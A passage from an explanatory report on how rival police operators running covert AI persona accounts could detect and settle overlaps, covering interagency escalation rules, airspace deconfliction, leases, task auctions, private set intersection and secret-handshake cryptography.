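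They could also divide the work, so that the agency kept talking to the suspect while the county traced the wallet's payments and looked for victims. Or both personas could continue within agreed limits. For example, each operator would warn the other before making an arrest or freezing the wallet.

A second persona may add little. Suppose the county's persona has a 20 per cent chance of obtaining a new payment account in the next two weeks, and the agency's has a 60 per cent chance. If the two chances are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8 × 0.4, or 68 per cent, only eight points more than the agency's alone. But two similar strangers may make the suspect wary. If that cut each persona's chance by a quarter, to 15 and 45 per cent, the combined chance would be about 53 per cent. The county would then help most by withdrawing, because the agency alone would have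 a 60 per cent chance.

If the registry shows that the suspect is really another operator's persona, there is no offender to compete for, and both operators should stop.

### From the two officers to headquarters

Human investigators whose operations overlap usually contact each other directly first and involve their superiors only if that fails. In June 2009 the DEA and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the parent agency of HSI, signed an agreement setting out this sequence. The two agencies had long had disputes over drug cases. The DEA led federal drug enforcement, and ICE agents could investigate drug crimes only with its authorisation and only in cases linked to the border.

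Under the agreement described in GAO's *Combatting Illicit Drugs* (2011), ICE had to notify the DEA of every drug investigation. If two cases overlapped, the agents' immediate supervisors were supposed to settle the matter. If they could not, the dispute went to a coordinator in each field office, then to the heads of the offices, and finally to a headquarters review team with three senior managers from each agency.

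The review team met on 31 May 2011, almost two years after the signing, and officials said they had not needed it to resolve any dispute. GAO contacted eight DEA and eight ICE field offices. Managers in all the DEA offices but only four of the ICE offices thought the agreement had improved deconfliction, perhaps because ICE had to send most of the notifications and the DEA received them. In seven of the ICE offices, the immediate supervisors generally reported no change. GAO had no figures from before the agreement, so it could not check whether deconfliction had improved.

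The review team may have gone unused because supervisors resolved every dispute, or because some disputes never reached headquarters. GAO's survey of Justice Department agents, which did not cover ICE, gives some reason to doubt the first explanation. Of the agents who had disagreed with another agency over roles, 78 per cent said the disagreement had harmed the investigation to some degree. Yet the inspection divisions of three of the four agencies judged cooperation by interviewing senior managers, who were unlikely to know about every disagreement, rather than agents.

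In a new agreement in January 2021, the DEA and HSI promised to create two training courses on working together, one of them joint. GAO's *Combatting Illicit Drugs* (2025) reports that they had not finished by February 2025 because they disagreed about the content, and that they had not used their procedure for resolving disputes to settle this one. GAO examined training and the authorisation of HSI agents, so its findings do not show how often investigations overlapped or how disputes in the field ended.

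Operators of persona agents would need a deadline for each stage of a dispute, and a default outcome if nobody decides in time, because a conversation with a fraudster cannot wait four years the way a training course can.

### Prosecutors who did not share information

Escalation also fails if one side withholds the information that would reveal a conflict. In February 2023, the office of the Deputy Attorney General, the Justice Department's second-ranking official, issued a deconfliction policy for cyber investigations. Prosecutors had to confirm that investigators, including those from agencies outside the department, had checked for overlaps at the start of a case and throughout it. They were to settle any conflict among themselves, with help from the department's computer crime section if needed, and refer unresolved conflicts to the Deputy Attorney General's office.

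The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Department of Justice's Strategy* (2024) looked at how this policy worked for ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The FBI told the auditors about two cases run by a federal agency outside the department. That agency's investigators would not share information with the FBI, which had possibly related cases. The federal prosecutors in charge of the two cases would not share it with the prosecutors on the FBI's cases either, although the policy was addressed to federal prosecutors. The computer crime section agreed that the prosecutors who withheld information were not following the policy's intent.

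Officials also said that some prosecutors' offices knew less about the policy than others. Some offices said they limited sharing because their duties to disclose evidence to defendants had expanded. Police forces might hesitate to exchange persona agents' transcripts for the same reason. The auditors described these concerns as anecdotal and did not measure how common they were. The FBI alone had 104 active ransomware investigations in February 2023, so one dispute is weak evidence of how often disputes occur.

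The Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors now includes the rule in its chapter *Cyber and Cyber-Enabled Crimes* (2023), last updated in January 2026. Prosecutors who discover an overlap must first discuss it with each other. They consider factors including how far the earlier investigation has progressed, which courts have jurisdiction, each office's experience and resources, and where the suspects, victims and evidence are. The chapter does not rank these factors, so two offices can each conclude that they should lead.

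If the offices cannot agree, the department's Criminal Division collects each side's account and the Deputy Attorney General's office decides. A separate division decides cases that involve terrorism or state-sponsored hackers. Once an office asks for a decision, no office may charge or arrest a target until the decision is made, unless there is an emergency and the office has explicit permission. This prevents an office from winning the dispute by acting first. Officials also consider how promptly each office shared information, so an office that hid its case may lose it.

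These rules bind federal prosecutors and cover major frauds involving digital assets. They exclude child exploitation and most ordinary internet fraud, so they don't apply to many cases in which police might use persona agents.

The choice of referee may affect how much the parties reveal. For decades, prosecutors led a large federal programme of task forces against organised crime. The programme closed in September 2025, and its cases went to new task forces led jointly by the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI. The Congressional Research Service's *Homeland Security Task Forces for Countering Transnational Organized Crime* (2026) describes a national centre, run by Homeland Security Investigations and the FBI, that checks the new task forces' targets for overlaps. Thomas Padden, a former acting director of the old programme, warned that agencies regularly tell prosecutors things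 they do not necessarily tell each other. His former position may have influenced this view, and there is no public comparison of how well the two systems find overlaps. But the argument also applies to covert operators, who would probably reveal more to a referee that does not run its own personas.

### How drone operators share airspace

Drone operators' software can find and resolve most conflicts before take-off without a telephone call. A standard from ASTM International describes the procedure. Each operator, or a company acting for it, files the blocks of airspace a flight will use and when it will use them. A shared service records roughly where and when each flight will take place and whose system holds the full plan. When another operator wants to fly nearby, its software queries the service for filings that might overlap, then requests the full plans from the systems that hold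 them.

Each plan has a code that changes whenever the plan does. To file a new flight, an operator must submit the current codes of all overlapping plans, which shows that its software has obtained those plans. If a code is missing or out of date, the service rejects the filing and lists the plans the operator still needs to look at.

Requiring operators to have the codes of overlapping plans before filing their own prevents conflicts that a search alone could miss. Suppose two operators search the same block of airspace at 9:00 and find it empty. The first files a plan at 9:01. The second tries to file at 9:02, but the service rejects its plan because it lacks the first operator's code. If the registry only allowed searches, both could have gone ahead. Two police forces could make the same mistake if they searched for a suspect at the same moment, found nothing and each activated a persona.

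The codes show that an operator has seen the other plans. Separate rules, which regulators can set, determine who gives way. Typically, a later flight has to plan around an earlier one of equal priority, while an emergency flight can displace both.

The safety case behind the standard estimated that checking plans in advance makes collisions between drones 100 to 1,000 times less likely. But the check protects only drones that stay within their filed airspace. Xue, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Benefit Analysis of Conformance Monitoring for Situation Awareness in UTM*, calculated when it would not be enough. If *q* is the share of flights that depart from their plans and *m* is the number of flights in an hour, their model puts the chance that advance checks protect all the flights at

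(1 − *q*/2)ᵐ⁽ᵐ⁻¹⁾

Suppose the collision risk without advance checks is 1 in 10,000 and the target is 1 in 10 million. The checks must work 99.9 per cent of the time. With two flights, one flight in 1,000 can stray from its plan, but with ten flights, only about one in 45,000 can. The model is probably too strict, because it treats every pair of flights as independent, although one stray drone affects all of its pairs at once. If only the individual flights are independent, about one in 5,000 can stray when there are ten flights. On either assumption, busier airspace requires either drones that follow their plans more closely or a monitoring service that reports deviations and updates the plans.

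Persona agents often depart from their plans too, for example when a suspect invites one to a private group. The persona's software should then update the registry and repeat the check for overlaps before it replies. The check would still miss some overlaps, because two personas on separate forums may be talking to one person who uses two names. Drones don't have this problem, since they cannot collide when they are in separate blocks of airspace. Drone operators also show each other their full plans, which many covert operators would refuse to do.

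### Claims that expire

A drone's claim on airspace ends with its flight, but an investigation has no fixed end, so a claim tied to one could last indefinitely. A lease solves this problem because it lapses unless the operator renews it. Computer networks use leases so that a machine that crashes while using a file doesn't lock the others out forever.

Suppose the registry grants seven-day leases on suspects, and an operator can renew a lease only if the suspect has replied in the past seven days. The county takes out a lease on 1 March. The suspect last replies to the retired teacher on 6 March, so the county can renew on 8 March but not on 15 March, when the agency can take over the lease. If renewal had no such condition, the county's software could renew the lease indefinitely without anyone at the county thinking about the case.

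A short lease frees neglected suspects quickly but may interrupt a slow conversation. If renewal had required the scammer to ask for money within a week, CHATTERBOX's operators would have lost the lease before the trading app came up on the twelfth day.

A persona may also keep sending messages after its lease has expired, perhaps because its software missed a notice. Computer systems can prevent this by giving each new lease a higher number and rejecting instructions that carry an older number. But a registry cannot block messages on Telegram, so the operator's own software would have to check the lease before sending each message.

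### Task auctions

An auction can give a task to the operator best able to do it. The computer scientist Reid Smith published one such method, the contract net protocol, in 1980. One machine, the manager, announces a task, the conditions for taking part and a deadline. Other machines reply with bids that describe how well they could do the work. The manager awards the task to the best bidder, which reports its results and can auction parts of the work to other machines.

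In the fraud case, the registry could act as manager and announce the task of obtaining another payment account from the suspect. The county would bid its 20 per cent chance of success and the agency its 60 per cent, so the agency would win.

Smith's machines worked towards a common goal and had no reason to exaggerate, but police forces may want recognition for an arrest, and the county could win an auction by bidding 90 per cent whatever its real chance of success. The registry could discourage this by comparing earlier bids with their results. If the county had won 20 auctions with bids of 90 per cent and succeeded in four of those cases, the registry could treat its next bid of 90 per cent as 20 per cent. New operators would have no record, so the registry could instead give every operator the same number of credits each month and let them bid credits for suspects. An operator that spent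 too many on one suspect would have fewer for the next.

### One suspect under three rules

The simplest rules for settling an overlap favour the operator that came first, the one the law puts in charge, or the one with the best access to the suspect.

| Rule | Who proceeds in the fraud case | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| First come | The county | It began on 1 March, a week before the agency |
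| Legal priority | The agency if the law gives it cross-border fraud, otherwise the county | Where the suspect and victims are, which neither operator knows yet |
| Best placed | The agency | The suspect has sent its persona a wallet address |

Giving priority to the operator who registered first is the easiest rule to automate, because the registry can compare two dates. It also rewards operators for registering early, which would make the registry more complete. But it does not account for the quality of the work, and an operator can abuse it by claiming suspects in bulk. Software could collect 10,000 account names from forums where fraudsters advertise and claim them all in an afternoon, after which no other operator could claim those suspects.

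The registry could limit each operator's claims to the number of conversations it can handle. An operator with 50 personas that each manage ten conversations would get 500 claims. Requiring a recent reply from each suspect would help less, since the operator's software could send everyone a greeting and many fraudsters would answer. An operator might also register several organisations to get more claims, so the registry would have to check who controlled each organisation.

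Legal priority shows which authority is responsible when the law is clear, but an operator can stretch its legal powers to claim a case. Under the 2009 agreement, an ICE drug case needed a "clearly articulable nexus to the border", and it was not enough that the drugs had once crossed the border. DEA staff in four of the eight offices that GAO contacted still complained that some ICE agents claimed cases on the grounds that all drugs come across the border. One ICE supervisor told GAO that a link was easy to show because cocaine, marijuana and heroin came from abroad, though other ICE supervisors in the same interview disagreed. The national agency in the fraud case could similarly call the fraud international because the suspect's messages passed through a foreign server.

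Two authorities may also disagree about which rule applies. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general claims the right of first refusal on all complaints about the department, including those sent to the Coast Guard's investigators. The Coast Guard's investigators say they follow a 2003 agreement between the two offices, as Government Executive (2026) reported.

Legal priority can also change quickly. According to a legal opinion from the Department of Justice (2025), HSI staff whom the department authorises to investigate drug offences must work under the DEA's supervision. ProPublica later reported that the plan for the new task forces would formally place the DEA below HSI and the FBI. A registry that automatically favoured the DEA would then need new settings. The law also provides little guidance on who should give way when a volunteer scambaiter and a university team pursue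 the same fraudster.

Choosing the best-placed operator makes the most of the access already gained, but it requires the operators to reveal how much access they have. It can also lead operators to race for more access after an alert. The county, for example, might tell its persona to send money in the hope of getting a wallet address of its own. The registry could remove this incentive by counting only what each operator had obtained before the alert.

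A registry could also combine the rules. The earlier operator would keep its lease by default, provided it stayed within a limit on the number of claims, and the other operator would have 48 hours to show that it had clear legal authority or much better access. Neither operator would arrest the suspect or freeze the wallet during that time, except in an emergency. In the fraud case, the agency would take over because the county's lease had lapsed. If the suspect had still been answering the retired teacher, the agency would have had to show the county or a referee the wallet address it had, which would have revealed some of what its persona had learned.

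## Finding overlaps without revealing covert identities

The county and the agency can't apply any of these rules until they learn they share a suspect. Operators that won't give their lists to a registry such as DICE need another way to find out which accounts, phone numbers and wallets they have in common without revealing anything else.

As in a registry, each list should contain the operator's own personas as well as its targets. If one of the county's personas is on the agency's list, the agency must be investigating it, because two operators don't own the same account. If one of the county's targets is on the list, it may be the agency's target or persona, and the county has to call the agency to find out which.

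### Why hashed lists fail

The two sides could try comparing hashes. A hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, and nobody can run the function backwards. The county would send the agency a hash of each entry on its list, and the agency would hash its own entries and look for matches.

But the agency can also hash numbers that are not on its list. Hagen, Weinert and colleagues, in *Contact Discovery in Mobile Messengers*, counted about 118 billion possible mobile numbers worldwide. A consumer graphics card hashed all of them in less than 150 seconds. At that speed, hashing the 506 million possible US mobile numbers would take less than a second, so the agency could recover every mobile number on the county's list.

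Usernames are more varied, but a guesser needs only a list of likely ones. Someone who has copied 100,000 usernames from forums where fraudsters advertise can hash them all almost instantly and see which ones the county is watching. Staff at the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, have warned companies that hashed data is not anonymous. In a 2022 case, the FTC alleged that the counselling service BetterHelp sent Facebook hashed email addresses, knowing that Facebook would recover the original addresses.

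Mixing a secret key into each hash would keep outsiders from guessing. But both operators need the key to produce comparable hashes, so each could still guess at the other's list.

### Private set intersection

Private set intersection is a cryptographic protocol that shows two parties which entries their lists share without revealing the rest. Rosulek and Trieu (2021), in *Compact and Malicious Private Set Intersection for Small Sets*, credit what is arguably the simplest version to Huberman, Franklin and Hogg, who published it in 1999. This version builds on Diffie-Hellman key agreement, which lets two strangers agree on a secret over a public channel.

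Each party chooses a secret exponent and raises numbers to that power. The protocol works because the order of the exponents makes no difference:

(*x*ᵃ)ᵇ = (*x*ᵇ)ᵃ

A small example uses arithmetic modulo 23, which keeps only the remainder after division by 23. Suppose the software converts the county's two account names to the numbers 2 and 3, and the agency's two account names to 3 and 13. The county's secret exponent is 3 and the agency's is 5.

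The county raises its numbers to the power of 3 and gets 8 and 27. Since 27 leaves a remainder of 4, the county sends 8 and 4. The agency raises its numbers to the power of 5 and sends 13 and 4. Each side then applies its own exponent to the numbers it received and returns the results.

| Entry | Holder | After the holder's exponent | After both exponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | County | 8 | 16 |
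| 3 | County | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | Agency | 13 | 12 |
| 13 | Agency | 4 | 18 |

The county's list is now {16, 12} and the agency's is {12, 18}, so the shared entry appears as 12 on both. If the agency returned the county's numbers in their original order, the county can see that 12 came from its second account. It learns nothing about the agency's other account except that it became 18.

The number 4 also appears on both lists after the first exponent, but this is a coincidence. It stands for 3 on the county's list and 13 on the agency's. Only numbers that have been raised to both exponents can be compared.

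Anyone could break this example by trying all ten useful exponents. Real systems typically use groups of about 2²⁵⁶ numbers, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the exponent in groups that large with today's computers. *Bifrost* (2026) describes the usual modern version, in which the parties multiply points on an elliptic curve by secret numbers instead of raising remainders to secret powers.

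The secret exponent prevents the attack on hashed lists. The agency cannot work out what a guessed telephone number would look like on the county's list, because it doesn't know the county's exponent. It can test the guess only by adding it to its own list and having the county process it, so the county can count and limit such requests.

### Running times

*Faster Than Ever* (Ling, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests a newer protocol that replaces nearly all the slow exponent calculations with fast hashing. The tests ran on a laptop, with the connection restricted to imitate slower networks.

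| Entries in each list | Local network | 100 megabits per second | 10 megabits per second | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65,536 | 0.02 s | 0.2 s | 1.6 s | 1.9 MB |
| 1,048,576 | 0.74 s | 3.3 s | 25.8 s | 30 MB |
| 16,777,216 | 14.4 s | 56.1 s | 447.7 s | 491 MB |

These times assume that both parties follow the protocol. A version that stays secure even if one party breaks the protocol took 3.8 seconds instead of 3.3 for a million entries at 100 megabits per second. Modern Diffie-Hellman versions need tens of seconds for lists of that size.

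Most covert operators have far shorter lists. For up to 500 entries, Rosulek and Trieu's improved Diffie-Hellman protocol was the fastest known method in 2021. By their formula, two operators with 256 entries each would exchange about 16 kilobytes. Computing power is therefore no obstacle to comparing lists of personas.

Comparisons among many operators are also fast. In *Multi-Party Private Set Intersection from Intersection-Gated Oblivious Pseudorandom Function* (2026), ten parties compared lists of 4,096 entries each in under two seconds, or in about four and a half seconds with protection against cheating. But the standard multi-party protocol finds only entries that appear on every list, and ten operators will rarely all pursue the same person. They could instead compare their lists in pairs, of which ten operators form 45. With a million entries per list, each comparison would take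 3.3 seconds, and all 45 would take about two and a half minutes.

Another variant reveals entries that appear on at least a chosen number of lists, which for covert operators would be two. *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) applies this method to a week of network logs from Canadian institutions, to find outside addresses that had contacted at least three of them within an hour. With 40 institutions and up to 220,011 addresses on a list, the final matching step took at most 438 seconds.

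### Financial investigators and satellite operators

Europe's financial intelligence units already use anonymous matching. These national bodies collect reports of suspicious transactions from banks and other companies, and they exchange information over a network called FIU.net, which has a matching tool called Ma3tch. *Ma3tch* (Kroon, 2013), a paper about the tool, expands the name as "autonomous anonymous analysis". *fintracer and friends* (2023) lists Ma3tch among commercial-grade tools for private set intersection.

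A related network, FCInet, uses Ma3tch to connect tax authorities and financial crime investigators. Software at each service turns local records into a filter, a coded form of the records that other services can use for matching. Each service chooses what goes into its filter, and the original records stay where they are, so the services can deconflict targets without a central registry. *Enhanced Exchange of Information in Financial Investigations* (Geelhoed and Hoving, 2021) reports that the filters cover people involved in tax or financial crime investigations.

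Filters could be easier to attack than the Diffie-Hellman exchange. If one service can check its records against another's filter without the other's help, it can also test guesses about what the filter contains, and nobody else would notice.

A shared tool also doesn't guarantee consistent use. AMLA (2026), the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority, reports that financial intelligence units exchange information in widely varying ways, even though FIU.net is their designated channel. The EU's *Article 73 Transitional management of FIU.net* (2024) requires the European Commission to transfer the network to AMLA by 10 July 2027.

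Satellite operators have a similar problem with more complicated data. They want to avoid collisions but treat their satellites' orbits as private. In 2014 the research organisation RAND proposed that operators calculate collision risks using secure multiparty computation, a family of methods for computing a joint result while keeping each party's inputs private.

In a simple form of the technique, an operator splits each secret number into two random-looking pieces and gives one to the other side. For example, it could split 42 into 77 and 65, which add up to 142, if both sides agree to keep only the last two digits of the sum. Neither piece alone reveals anything about the number. The two computers calculate with the pieces and combine their results only at the end, so the operators see the final result but not each other's inputs.

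Hemenway, Lu and colleagues (2016), in *High-precision Secure Computation of Satellite Collision Probabilities*, built a working system that gives two operators the probability that their satellites will collide. It estimates a complex double integral to high precision, which took a few minutes on an ordinary laptop. The security proof covers operators who follow the protocol, and the paper explains how to add checks against those who don't.

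Researchers are still developing such systems. *Interpolation of Satellite Orbital States in the Context of ShareSat* (Varkel, 2026) added a way to estimate a satellite's position between recorded points without revealing those points. In tests on European Space Agency data, only one configuration was precise enough for both position and velocity.

The satellite method could help with planned meetings. If two police teams are preparing drug purchases in neighbouring buildings, private set intersection would find nothing because they have no address in common, but a secure calculation of the distance between them would reveal the danger. The satellite work is weaker evidence about operators who are trying to expose one another, because a covert operator may gain by entering false data, whereas a satellite operator that enters a false orbit puts its own satellite at risk.

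### List sizes and matches

Private set intersection normally reveals how long each list is, as Ling and colleagues and OpenMined's *Private set intersection with Diffie-Hellman* both point out. Some operators consider even that too sensitive. The German government, for example, refused to say how many fake accounts it had.

Operators can hide how many accounts they have by agreeing on a fixed list length, such as 10,000 entries, and filling the empty places with random strings that match nothing. An operator with 300 accounts would add 9,700 strings. The extra work is negligible, since comparing even lists of 65,536 entries takes a fifth of a second at 100 megabits per second.

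A match also tells the agency that the county is interested in an account. In Ling and colleagues' protocol, only one party receives the result. That party could keep quiet about the match and rush to arrest the suspect. Running the comparison in both directions doesn't fully solve this, because whichever party gets the first answer can stop before the other gets one.

A more cautious version reveals only the number of matches. If there are none, both operators can carry on, and otherwise they know they should talk. Ling and colleagues' version took 20.1 seconds for a million entries at 100 megabits per second, about six times as long as ordinary matching. However, an operator can still find out whether a particular account is on the other's list by submitting that account and filling the rest of its own list with random strings.

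*Hidden Elo* (2026) notes that some protocols give no result until the lists share a minimum number of entries. A minimum of five would stop someone who has only a single guess, but it would also hide a single collision, which is often what the operators need to find. An attacker who already knew of four shared suspects from an earlier joint case could list them with a fifth account and learn whether it matched.

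### Dishonest guesses

Hagen and colleagues point out that a party using private set intersection can fill its list with guesses. Protection against cheating prevents a party from gaining by departing from the protocol, but it cannot ensure that the accounts on the party's list come from a real investigation.

WhatsApp lets users find out which phone numbers in their address books have accounts. It does not use private set intersection for this, but a guesser can exploit it in the same way, because it also reveals whether a given number is on a list. Gegenhuber, Frenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp*, generated 63 billion plausible mobile numbers and tested them from a single university server, at more than 100 million an hour. They found 3.5 billion accounts. WhatsApp did not block the queries at the time, but it later introduced limits that the researchers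 confirmed were effective.

Someone hunting for personas would need far fewer guesses. For example, a corrupt officer checking a drug seller's new customers might submit only the 20 who contacted the seller that day.

If personas' software checked every new contact, an operator with 50 personas that each meet ten strangers a day would submit 500 accounts daily, and the officer's 20 would not stand out. Comparing full lists once a night would give fewer chances to ask targeted questions, but two personas could talk for most of a day before anyone learned of the collision.

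### Query limits

A limit on new entries prevents mass guessing. If each operator could add 500 accounts a day, someone with a million scraped usernames would need about five and a half years to test them all. The limit would not stop the officer who checks 20 customers, and a lower limit would prevent busy operators from checking all their contacts.

The encryption makes such a limit harder to enforce, because the other side cannot see which entries are new. Hagen and colleagues designed two schemes to address this problem in messaging apps. One handles updates on existing contacts separately from searches for new ones. They calculated that it would allow limits 31.6 times as strict as Signal's if 0.1 per cent of the registered users changed each day. The other stores a small sealed record of the user's contacts, which the server can use to count how many have changed but not to identify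 which ones. Covert operators could use the second scheme to count each other's new entries, but they would have to keep a record for every partner.

### Proof that an entry is genuine

Some protocols accept only entries that a trusted authority has approved. For covert operators, a judge or an independent supervisor could sign each account after seeing a reason to investigate it, and unsigned accounts would never produce a match. An operator could show that a persona was its own by messaging the signer from the persona's account.

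Requiring a signer's approval would hinder the corrupt officer, who would need a plausible case for each customer. But the signer might see every covert identity, which would recreate much of the danger of a central registry. Approval also takes time, so software could no longer check a stranger within seconds. Universities, volunteers and foreign police forces may have no signer that the others accept. Cryptographers are trying to make the technique more efficient, for example in *Bandwidth Efficient Partial Authorized PSI* (Koster, Falzon and Markatou, 2025), but operators would still have to decide whom to trust.

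### A neutral body that receives the matches

The operators could also agree that only a neutral body learns of matches. *Labeled Delegated PSI and its Applications in the Public Sector* (Verslype, Kerschbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes such a protocol, developed with a government organisation that links tax, health and other personal records. The data suppliers learn nothing, not even the size of one another's lists. The neutral body, called the collector, sees a pseudonym for each match instead of the real identifier. It can also read any information the suppliers attached to matching records, but not what they attached to other records.

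Covert operators could attach a duty desk's telephone number and the word "persona" or "target" to each entry. If the agency's target matched one of the county's personas, the collector could call the county first and ask the agency to justify its interest before telling it anything. An operator that submitted guesses would get no automatic answer. Operators could also list a few trap accounts, which exist on popular forums but never contact anyone. If one operator kept matching these accounts, the collector would have reason to suspect that operator of submitting scraped usernames.

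The collector has to work quickly and at all hours, or the personas will keep deceiving each other while it makes inquiries. It also learns which organisations' operations overlap, even if it never sees an account name. The protocol is secure only if the collector does not collude with any operator. A corrupt collector and a corrupt police officer could together submit guesses and see which ones matched.

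Of the three remedies, the neutral body does most to stop the officer who checks a few customers, because it can withhold the answer. It would work best alongside a limit on new entries, which would leave it fewer suspicious matches to investigate.

### One target with several accounts

All these methods can miss an overlap when the operators know the same person by different accounts. In the simplest cases, only the format differs. One operator may write a telephone number with a country code and the other without it, so the protocol fails to match them. Operators can prevent this by agreeing on a standard format.

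The problem is harder when the accounts really are different. If the county knows a fraudster by a Telegram username and the agency knows the same person by a WhatsApp number, their lists have nothing in common. Each operator should therefore enter every account, number and wallet it has linked to the target. Suppose a fraudster has five accounts and each operator knows one of them at random. They have a 20 per cent chance of knowing the same one. If each knows two, the chance of at least one match rises to

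1 − (3/5 × 2/4) = 70 per cent

If a fraudster has ten accounts and two operators each know two of them at random, the chance that the operators have at least one account in common is only 38 per cent. The chance would be higher if the fraudster showed everyone the same accounts first, and lower if the operators worked on different platforms.

Fuzzy private set intersection looks for entries that are close to each other instead of identical. Verslype and colleagues warn that it requires far more computing resources than exact matching because the parties have to compare many more entries, but it is getting faster. *Efficient Fuzzy Private Set Intersection from Secret-shared OPRF* (2026) presents a protocol that was 50 times as fast as one earlier protocol and 145 times as fast as another in a test with 65,536 entries on each side.

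Fuzzy matching could connect "goldtrader88" with "goldtrader_88", or two slightly different copies of a profile picture if the software first converted them to lists of numbers. It would be useless for telephone numbers, because similar numbers usually belong to strangers, and it cannot connect two usernames that have nothing in common. Accepting looser matches would find more of a target's accounts but also produce more false matches, each of which would reveal an entry that the operators had no need to share.

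## Signals by which hidden agents recognise their own side

Operators cannot prevent a collision by comparing lists if one of them has not joined the comparison or has left out the account its persona is using. The two personas then meet without warning and must recognise each other during the conversation by a signal that only their own side can produce. The evidence on such signals comes from military equipment, cryptographic designs and laboratory games, not from deployed persona agents.

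### Friend or foe in the air

Early radar showed friendly and hostile aircraft as the same kind of blip. In September 1939, British Spitfires shot down two British Hurricanes and killed one of the pilots, an incident known as the Battle of Barking Creek. Air forces came to rely on identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a transponder, a radio aboard the aircraft, replies to an interrogation signal. An early British version amplified and returned the radar signal, which made the aircraft's blip larger. Later versions could reply with a code number.

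A fixed code works like a password, so an enemy who records it can repeat it until the air force changes it. A transponder that replies to every query also reveals its own aircraft's position. During the Second World War, British night fighters carried a device that triggered the transponders of German aircraft and used the replies to find them.

A challenge with a keyed reply prevents copying. The interrogator and the transponder hold the same secret key. The interrogator sends a random number, the challenge, and the transponder combines it with the key in a calculation that is impossible without the key. The interrogator does the same calculation and compares the results. If there are a million possible challenges, an eavesdropper who has recorded 1,000 exchanges can answer only one new challenge in 1,000, and real systems can use far more challenges. NATO's Mark XII system, which gradually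 replaced an older one in the 1970s, can encrypt its challenges, so a transponder can ignore an interrogator that lacks the key.

Persona agents could use the same method, but a suspect might relay messages between them. Suppose a fraudster is talking to both the county's persona, a retired teacher, and the agency's persona, a widowed engineer. When the county's persona sends a challenge, the fraudster forwards it to the agency's persona and passes back the correct reply. The county then mistakes the fraudster for a colleague and withdraws. The software can prevent this by including both parties' account numbers in the calculation of the reply. The agency's persona would then produce a reply that is correct for its own conversation with the fraudster but wrong for the county's conversation.

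A shared key also exposes every persona if a criminal steals one persona's copy. The operators cannot tell whose copy leaked, and they have to replace every copy.

### How a secret handshake works

A secret handshake is an exchange by which members of a group recognise each other while outsiders learn nothing. In 2003, Balfanz, Durfee and colleagues proposed a method that gives each member a different key, in *Secret Handshakes from Pairing-Based Key Agreements*. A later paper, *Private handshakes*, gives the example of FBI agents at a hacker convention who want to recognise each other without alerting the rest of the audience.

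An authority runs the group and holds a secret number. It gives each member a pseudonym, which the member can show to anyone, and a private key that the authority calculates from the pseudonym and its secret number. When two members meet, they exchange pseudonyms. Each combines its own private key with the other's pseudonym, and both get the same value.

Ordinary multiplication shows why this works. Suppose the authority's secret is 3, and the software converts the county persona's pseudonym to 4 and the agency persona's to 5. Their private keys are 3 × 4 = 12 and 3 × 5 = 15. Each persona multiplies its private key by the other's number, so the county's gets 12 × 5 = 60 and the agency's gets 15 × 4 = 60. An outsider whose pseudonym converts to 7 has no private key. If it guesses 20, it gets 20 × 4 = 80, which doesn't match the county persona's 12 × 7 = 84.

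Ordinary numbers would be insecure, because the county could divide 12 by 4 and discover the authority's secret. The real protocol uses points on an elliptic curve, as modern private set intersection does, because the multiplication is impractical to undo. It combines two points with a function called a pairing, written *e* here, which has the property

*e*(*s* × *A*, *B*) = *e*(*A*, *s* × *B*)

*A* and *B* are the points that represent the two pseudonyms, and *s* is the authority's secret. The county's persona can calculate the left side with its private key, *s* × *A*, and the agency's persona can calculate the right side with its own, *s* × *B*.

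The personas never send the shared value itself. They prove that they know it in three messages:

1. The county's persona sends its pseudonym and a random number.
2. The agency's persona sends its own pseudonym, another random number, and a hash of the shared value together with both pseudonyms, both random numbers and the digit 0.
3. The county's persona checks this hash and replies with a hash of the same items, but with the digit 1.

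The random numbers make old recordings useless, and changing the digit stops an impostor from passing the test by sending back the hash it just received.

If the agency's persona were an ordinary suspect, the hash would be wrong and the county's persona would know that its contact was not a member. The suspect could not tell which group the county's persona belonged to. Balfanz and colleagues proved these properties assuming that a certain mathematical problem about pairings is too hard to solve.

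The county's persona could stop after the second message, when it knew that the agency's persona was a member but had not yet proved its own membership. Only a member can gain from this, because nobody else can learn anything from the hash.

The authority can also build a role into each key. For example, the agency's persona could complete a handshake only with personas that have a key for fraud investigations. In 2003, a handshake took 2.2 seconds on a desktop computer, which was already acceptable.

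An observer can still see that two accounts performed a handshake, and may learn more from whether they keep talking afterwards. If only the police use handshakes, attempting one exposes a persona. Balfanz and colleagues therefore expected the protocol to give the best protection if many groups used it routinely, for example as part of ordinary secure internet connections. A drug seller who received a long string of random characters from a persona would probably stop replying, so the method would suit persona agents only if messaging services also ran such exchanges for ordinary users.

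### Stolen keys

Anyone who steals a persona's private key can pose as that persona and recognise other members. A drug seller with a stolen key, for example, could test whether each new customer is a member. If the authority obtains a record of one of these handshakes, it can look up the pseudonym and find out whose key was stolen. Thieves who pool several stolen keys still cannot impersonate members whose keys they don't have.

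The authority can publish a list of revoked pseudonyms and tell members to refuse handshakes with them. The length of the list depends on how members use their pseudonyms. If a persona uses a new one for each handshake, observers cannot connect its conversations. But if a thief steals the keys of a persona with 1,000 unused pseudonyms, the authority must add 1,000 entries to the list. A persona that always uses the same pseudonym adds only one entry, but two suspects who compared the pseudonyms they had seen would know they had met the same persona.

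A revocation list also fails if some personas have an old copy. To avoid this, the authority can build a date into each key, so that a key stolen on Monday no longer works on Tuesday. It can publish the new keys encrypted so that each member can read only their own. Operators whose software already connects to a server could collect a new key every day with little extra work.

None of this stops a corrupt officer with a valid key, such as Carl Force in the Silk Road case. As with registry searches, operators could limit the damage by having their software report every successful handshake to both duty desks.

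### Who would run the authority for rivals

Members of one police force may trust their own headquarters to issue keys, but rival operators have less reason to trust each other. *Taming Big Brother Ambitions*, by Manulis, Poettering and Tsudik, examines what a dishonest authority could do. It could create phantom members to find real ones, and recognise personas in handshakes by the pseudonyms it had issued them. In some designs, including that of Balfanz and colleagues, it could also work out the keys that two members use to encrypt their later messages.

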